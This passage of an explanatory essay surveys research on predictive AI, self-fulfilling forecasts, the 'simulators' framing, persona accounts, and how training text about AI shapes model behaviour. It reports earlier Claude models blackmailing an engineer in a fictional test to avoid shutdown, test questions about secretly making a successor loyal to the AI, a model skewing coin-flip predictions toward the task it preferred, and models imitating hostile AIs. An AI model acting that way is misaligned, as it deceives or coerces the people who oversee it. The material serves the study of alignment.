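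When both conditions hold and the reaction to single numbers is continuous, the answer is the interval from the baseline to the self-consistent number that repeated retraining would reach from that baseline. For the original bank, this interval is 0.15 to 0.20. If depositors adopt any number in it, the risk will be between 0.1875 and 0.20. The interval includes values below 0.1875 only because depositors might ignore the forecast.

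The width of the interval is a useful warning. For the nervous depositors, whose risk is 0.1 + 0.8q, it runs from 0.1 to 0.5, which shows that their reactions could greatly increase the danger. But for the depositors who panic only at high forecasts, the baseline of 0.1 is already self-consistent, so the answer is 0.1, as it would be for a passive system.

Heitzig argues that the oracle can leave out the distant possibilities because people who start from the baseline won't reach them on their own. This is reasonable if the oracle is their only source of information. But if a rival newspaper announces 0.7, the risk rises to 0.9, a possibility the oracle's answer left out.

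The answer can also depend heavily on the baseline. If the startup's reaction satisfied both conditions, a baseline of 0.79 would give an interval from 0.1 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 would give one from 0.81 to 0.9. A small error in estimating what happens when the oracle says nothing could therefore turn a discouraging answer into an encouraging one.

### Acting on an interval

Many decisions are the same for every number in an interval. If a forecast puts the risk of a bank run at 15 to 20 percent, a central bank that lends whenever the risk is above 10 percent can decide to lend, and one that lends only above 25 percent can decide not to lend. When the threshold falls inside the interval, a cautious decision-maker can use the upper end. Similarly, a regulator setting aside money for a thousand such banks might plan for 200 runs.

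Heitzig suggests a similar use in LawZero's Scientist AI, whose guardrail compares an estimated probability of harm with a limit. With a range of estimates, the guardrail could, for instance, release answers whose whole range is below the limit, withhold those whose whole range is above it, and refer the rest to a person.

The founder still doesn't know whether to aim for 0.1 or 0.9. Heitzig intends the oracle to leave that choice to the people who read its answer, but they may need more help than an interval provides. They can't tell from "0.10 to 0.90" that 0.5 is not self-consistent, or that success becomes likely only if people expect it to be more than 80 percent likely.

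### Responses to answers never given

Both approaches depend on outcomes that nobody sees, those of the actions not taken and of the sets not reported.

Developers can avoid grading sets, which is difficult with a proper scoring rule. In Heitzig's design, a neural network estimates the probability of the event after each possible report, and separate code uses these estimates to find the smallest self-consistent set. The network is trained with an ordinary log loss on its estimate for the report that the oracle released. As long as this training signal never passes through the search, the network isn't rewarded for affecting which set the search selects.

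But most possible reports will never be released. With probabilities rounded to two decimal places, an oracle could report any of 101 single numbers, 5,151 intervals or more than 10³⁰ sets. Under the conditions behind the simple formula, the search needs only the reactions to single numbers between the baseline and the equilibrium. For the original bank, an oracle could learn these by varying its announcements between 0.15 and 0.20. The even-handed version needs the reaction to every number from 0 to 1, including alarming forecasts that a responsible newspaper would not publish as an experiment. Heitzig lists estimating these unseen reactions as an open problem.

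A mistaken estimate of how strongly people react can make the whole interval wrong. For instance, if an oracle learned a slope of 0.1 from simulated depositors when the true slope was 0.25, it would report an interval from 0.15 to about 0.167, and the actual risk would then be about 0.19, outside that interval. The interval would also be narrower than the correct one, so the oracle would seem more precise. Its width depends on how strongly the oracle expects people to react and doesn't account for possible error in that expectation.

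## Language models as simulators

A newspaper could also get its bank forecast by giving an ordinary language model a headline and letting it write the article. Such a model first learns from existing text, so it is in the same position as an oracle trained on old bank records. An influential account of what language models are, and why they might be safer than other AI systems, relies on this.

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes language models as simulators. It mainly compares them to the laws of physics, which apply to people whatever their plans are. A language model can likewise write a smuggler who plans a route across several borders, and it has to work out much of the plan to write it convincingly. But the same model will just as readily write the customs officer who catches the smuggler, and the smuggler disappears when the scene changes. The essay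 calls such characters *simulacra*, to distinguish them from the simulator that produces them.

On this view, being good at prediction doesn't require a model to have any particular goal. It can write characters who pursue any goal, cleverly or badly, since a good predictor of chess games also has to predict the blunders of weak players. The essay adds that training gives a model no direct incentive to control its own prompts, because it never affects them during training.

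### When a model reads its own text

Once people use the model, its input includes its own output and users' replies to it. The training text contains people's replies to each other but no replies to this model. Log loss on that text therefore measures how well the model continues what people wrote, and is only indirect evidence of how well it continues its own writing.

*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* gives an example of how much the two can differ. The example starts with a good language model and adds a marker token that appears nowhere in the training text. Until the marker appears, the altered model gives it a probability of 1 percent at every step and multiplies all other probabilities by 0.99. Once the marker has appeared, the model repeats it forever.

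On text that people wrote, the marker never comes up, so the only cost is that the correct token always gets 99 percent of its former probability. This raises the log loss by

−ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 per token,

which is very little. But when the model generates text, the chance that it gets through n tokens without the marker is 0.99ⁿ. About 63 percent of its 100-token outputs will contain the marker, and so will 99.996 percent of its 1,000-token outputs. The repetition isn't essential either. Because the training text never includes the marker, the model could do anything at all after it without increasing the loss any further.

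Pinsker's inequality limits how bad this can get. Suppose a model's log loss is c per token above the lowest achievable. Over n tokens, the probability that its output has some property can differ from the probability for the original text by at most √(nc/2). With c = 0.01, the limit is 0.22 for 10 tokens and 0.71 for 100, so the marker example is not far from the worst case. Beyond 200 tokens, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the difference.

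The same essay describes a case in which the added loss is zero. Suppose every document in the training text starts with a 30-token code, computed from the next 30 tokens by a method that is easy to check but practically impossible to reverse. A model that writes its own document has to produce the code first, and then can't find 30 tokens that match it. But the model can easily detect the mismatch and so distinguish its own writing from the training text. It could then behave in any way from that point on, and no test on human documents would reveal this, because their codes always match.

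The examples prove only that a low loss doesn't guarantee realistic output. Nobody would build either model on purpose, and a perfect predictor would generate text exactly like the original. In practice, models often get stuck repeating themselves in ways people almost never do, which the essay tentatively attributes to this gap between low loss and realistic output. A model that treats its own words as an expert's, as in the example of the prize and the frog, also goes wrong only when it generates text.

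The essay's other objection is to the word "simulation". Its example is a news story that begins with Senator John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. One OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90 percent to the story being from the satirical newspaper The Onion, but it presumably had little basis for telling which of the paper's writers wrote it. Its prediction for the next word averages over all the possible writers, so it isn't a simulation of any one of them.

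Defenders of the account replied in the comments that they had always taken a simulation to mean a range of possible worlds, which narrows as the text supplies more information. The critic agreed that janus had meant this, but thought the word usually suggests something else. Some defenders also argued that "predictor" is more misleading because it makes people imagine a single agent that wants to minimise its loss, whereas "simulator" at least separates the model from its characters. Another suggestion was to treat the text as the state of the simulated world and the model as the rule that updates it. The critic replied that this adds little, since any random process fits that description if its state includes its whole history.

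These are reasonable defences of the word, but they don't refute the marker example, which counts against the essay's stronger suggestion that training a model to predict text pushes it towards simulations that behave just like the training text.

### Predicting text by other AIs

A model that predicts extremely well can still be dangerous, depending on whose text it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a system that predicts a camera's feed. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, from someone writing a page to a developer collecting it. To predict the text, the model has to infer what was in front of the camera, including who was writing. It treats a prompt as an observation and continues the prompt by inferring what sort of situation would have produced it.

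A user can therefore specify what a document looks like, but not whether it is true. When the researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added the name of a research group and the words "Technical Report", it wrote a report claiming to present a full solution. The second prompt made such a claim more likely, but the claim is not evidence that the model had solved the problem.

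The likely author also depends on how good the document is. In 1990, the best guess for who played an exceptionally strong game of chess was a human grandmaster, but by 2022 it was a computer. Suppose, similarly, that AI systems write 1 percent of all documents, and that one in a thousand AI documents reaches some very high standard, but only one in a million human documents does. A document that reaches the standard then has a 91 percent chance of having an AI author, so a user who asks for work of that quality is mostly asking the model to predict another AI's output.

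Hubinger and colleagues saw a hint of this in an older model, which ended a bland article about the future of AI with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author at the start of the article, the model gave the name Sophia instead. However, its developers had trained it to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

Predicting another AI is risky if that AI might be hostile. For example, researchers might prompt a model with the opening of a paper, dated next year, that completely solves the problem of making advanced AI safe. Because people are unlikely to solve it within a year, the model might predict that a powerful AI wrote the paper to mislead its readers, and would then imitate that AI. The imitation would be imperfect, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should take advice from a human expert who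 is trying to imitate a malign superintelligence.

Asking the model to predict future research is fairly safe if the model forecasts few hostile AIs in the future, but in that case the world was probably going to be fairly safe anyway. The method fails if the model forecasts many, which is when people most need help.

Developers could try to remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns that its "camera" never records any. But some would probably remain, and a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. Users could also limit their requests to work that a person might plausibly have done. It would be a mistake to extend such work by feeding the model's output back in as a new prompt, because a year's worth of research is even less likely to be human if it appears overnight.

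A different problem arises if the model infers that it wrote the text it is reading. Whatever it writes next is then a correct prediction of what it would write next. The model is like an oracle whose forecasts are all self-consistent, so knowing that it predicts accurately doesn't tell us what it will write.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real models. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the models of the time mostly imitated present-day text, even when a prompt gave a future date. One model often classified a newspaper article as genuine when it was dated before 2022 and as fake when it was dated later. A model that isn't really predicting future text is less likely to imitate future AIs.

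### Text about AI as training data

Language models also influence their successors, because developers train new models on a web that contains the output of old ones. Early research on this loop was mostly about the loss of variety. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that if each generation of models learns only from the output of the one before, rare material disappears first and the output eventually degenerates, a process now known as *model collapse*. If, for example, each generation trains on 1,000 documents from its predecessor, an idea found in one document in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first round, after which it can't come back. But in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models don't collapse if developers keep the original human text and add the new text to it.

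More recent work is about what models learn from descriptions of AI. When developers first trained language models to act as helpful AI assistants, the training text contained no such assistants to imitate. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argued that this left the assistant's character largely undefined. According to a summary of the argument in *Jan's shortform*, the details were filled in only as text about the assistant entered the training data of later models.

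If so, a prediction about AI could fulfil itself even if no person acted on it, because the model in training is also a reader. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner warned that a model trained to predict blog posts about powerful AIs with bad goals may be more likely to adopt such goals. (*Misaligned* behaviour is behaviour that conflicts with what an AI's developers or users intend.)

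Models can turn descriptions into behaviour. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model on many sentences stating that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it responded in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

It is unclear whether ordinary writing about AI has a noticeable effect. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls any one text "a drop in the ocean", because thousands of stories about good and bad AIs already exist. It adds that if the effect proved important, developers could filter the data, which would be much easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing the dangers of AI. Evan Hubinger, commenting on *the void*, agreed with nearly all of it but doubted that talk of future problems matters much. Even Turner described the hypothesis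 as "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The researchers compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed other non-human minds as evil, about 9 percent of the text. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

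Each model then answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The table shows what percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

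| Training text | Situations in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 |

A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so even the model with the extra misaligned examples showed no real preference for misbehaving. Those examples also made no difference in situations they didn't cover. The best evidence for Turner's hypothesis is the second row, where removing text about AI lowered the rates by 14 and 18 points. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

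Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training in conversation and safety, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model with misaligned examples also did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the hypothesis suggests. This may be because it is easier to train a model out of bad behaviour that it already represents clearly.

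The timing of the examples may matter as much as the amount. Adding 500 million tokens of aligned examples at the end of the initial training gave a final rate of 15 percent, while adding about ten times as many tokens throughout gave 13 percent. The aligned examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world, and the models were much smaller than commercial ones.

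Anthropic has evidence from its Claude models, which are larger, though it doesn't publish their sizes. In a test with a fictional scenario, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations rather than tasks in which the model acts by itself. They think Claude took the unfamiliar prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from its training text about AIs in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

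To change these expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of how the company wants Claude to behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers are unsure why the stories work. They wrote many of them to show a character with good mental health, but concede that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work equally well.

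Both experiments used far more text than any one writer produces, and the researchers chose it for its effect, so the results don't contradict the AI Futures Project's argument about the single story. They do show that developers can change a model's behaviour considerably by choosing the text about AI it is trained on.

### What reinforcement learning changes

After the initial training, developers of commercial models use reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers or completed tasks. As described earlier, this can make a model less myopic and reward it for influencing the people who rate its answers. The observation in *Simulators* that a model never affects its own prompts during training doesn't apply at this stage.

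The simulator account can still survive if developers also penalise the model for departing from its original predictions. If p(x) is the probability that the original model gave to a text x, r(x) is the text's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty, then ideal training gives x a probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(r(x)/β).

Suppose that the original model writes a helpful reply 1 percent of the time, and that this reply earns a reward of 1 while all others earn nothing. With β = 0.5, the helpful reply becomes 7 percent likely. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.1 makes it 99.6 percent likely, because the rewards then matter more relative to the original predictions. In both cases the result is the old predictor with more weight on some of the texts it could already write. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat this kind of training as another way of giving a predictive model an observation,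 much like a prompt, although they were unsure whether models trained on human feedback are best understood as predictors.

Evidence conflicts on whether reinforcement learning preserves what a model has learned from documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, and those already trained on the constitutional documents continued to outperform the one that wasn't. But they chose training tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged.

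Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when the later training is less helpful. Their models acted as dispatchers who choose a ship for a trading run. The researchers first trained the models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the ship that the charter required was also the most profitable. Like the months of old data in the subsidy example, these examples fit two rules equally well, one to follow the charter and one to choose the most profitable ship.

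When the charter and profit later conflicted, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90 percent of the time, so the documents had determined which of the two motives prevailed. In a second training run, 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, were changed to show the dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, and the rate fell to 13 percent. In conversation, the two versions of the model answered questions about the charter equally well and endorsed it about equally often, so an examiner who only asked questions would have missed the change.

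Baines and colleagues also replaced the examples with reinforcement learning, using a model with 26 billion parameters. When the model learned from examples, reading about the charter had raised the rate at which it followed the charter by 34 points. When it learned from rewards without reasoning first, the gain was only 8 points, and it usually chose profit. The rewards didn't favour profit, since both motives led to the same choices during training. Perhaps comparing prices was easier for the model than checking seven rules. When the researchers let a model reason before it answered, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper ship.

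These results come from an artificial task, and the researchers acknowledge that AI companies may use better methods. Still, the results suggest that what a model reads about AI matters most where later training doesn't determine how it behaves. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

### What persona accounts keep

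The current descendant of the simulator account is the *persona selection model*. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as first learning to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, and users mostly interact with this character. The account keeps janus's distinction between the model and its characters, but it replaces the endless series of characters with a single persistent one.

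Viewing language models as simulators explains some otherwise puzzling results. Models that learn to put security flaws into code without being asked may also start to express a wish to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would have written it, and someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious. If the user explicitly asks for flawed code in the same examples, the broader change doesn't occur. The request explains the flaws, so they are no longer evidence of bad character.

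The character isn't completely stable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that it combines many familiar character types, and that models can drift away from it and behave unexpectedly. Marks and colleagues report that emotional conversations can cause this drift.

They are less sure whether the Assistant accounts for everything a model does. In what they call the operating system view, the model is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant, and any goals belong to the Assistant. In the opposing view, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves those goals. An intermediate possibility is that training produces a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged, even if no character wants that.

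One of their experiments tested whether a trained model still makes honest predictions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the model will get a harmless puzzle about dice, and if it lands tails, the model will have to help poison a city's water supply. Asked to predict the user's next word, the model gave heads a probability of 88 percent and tails 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the message, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Before the later training, the model usually gave probabilities near 50 percent.

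A pure predictor would not favour either side of the coin, so the later training had affected the model's predictions even when it was completing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the simulator account, in which the finished model is still a pure predictor. But a good deal of the original predictor remains. When Marks and colleagues gave another Claude model a request for a poem about cats without marking it as part of a conversation, the model continued it as a fragment of a computer file, much as a model without assistant training would.

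*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tested whether an open model with 32 billion parameters behaves like a pure predictor of its own persona, Qwen3. The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 holds a certain false belief. A pure predictor should then express that belief when playing Qwen3, even if it had learned elsewhere that the belief is false. The model did this to a moderate extent when the belief was a harmless mistake about biochemistry, but much less when the belief could hurt someone, such as the mistaken idea that a toxic compound forms only at high temperatures.

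The researchers concluded that the model mostly behaves as if it is Qwen3, but shows some signs of being a separate predictor that imitates Qwen3. Those signs might also appear because telling a model that it is Qwen3 works as an instruction to act the way the documents describe.

Nobody knows whether personas will remain a good guide as developers use more reinforcement learning. The essay *How does reinforcement learning affect models* finds it easy to see how training on examples could select among existing characters, but questions whether training on rewards works the same way. A comment on *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which large amounts of reinforcement learning distort the existing character instead of switching to another. Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour from scratch, but they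 noticed no decline in the persona account's usefulness during 2025, when such training expanded considerably. However, *LLM assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* (2026) argues that newer models have less coherent personas than older ones, and notes that recent models often change direction abruptly mid-answer.
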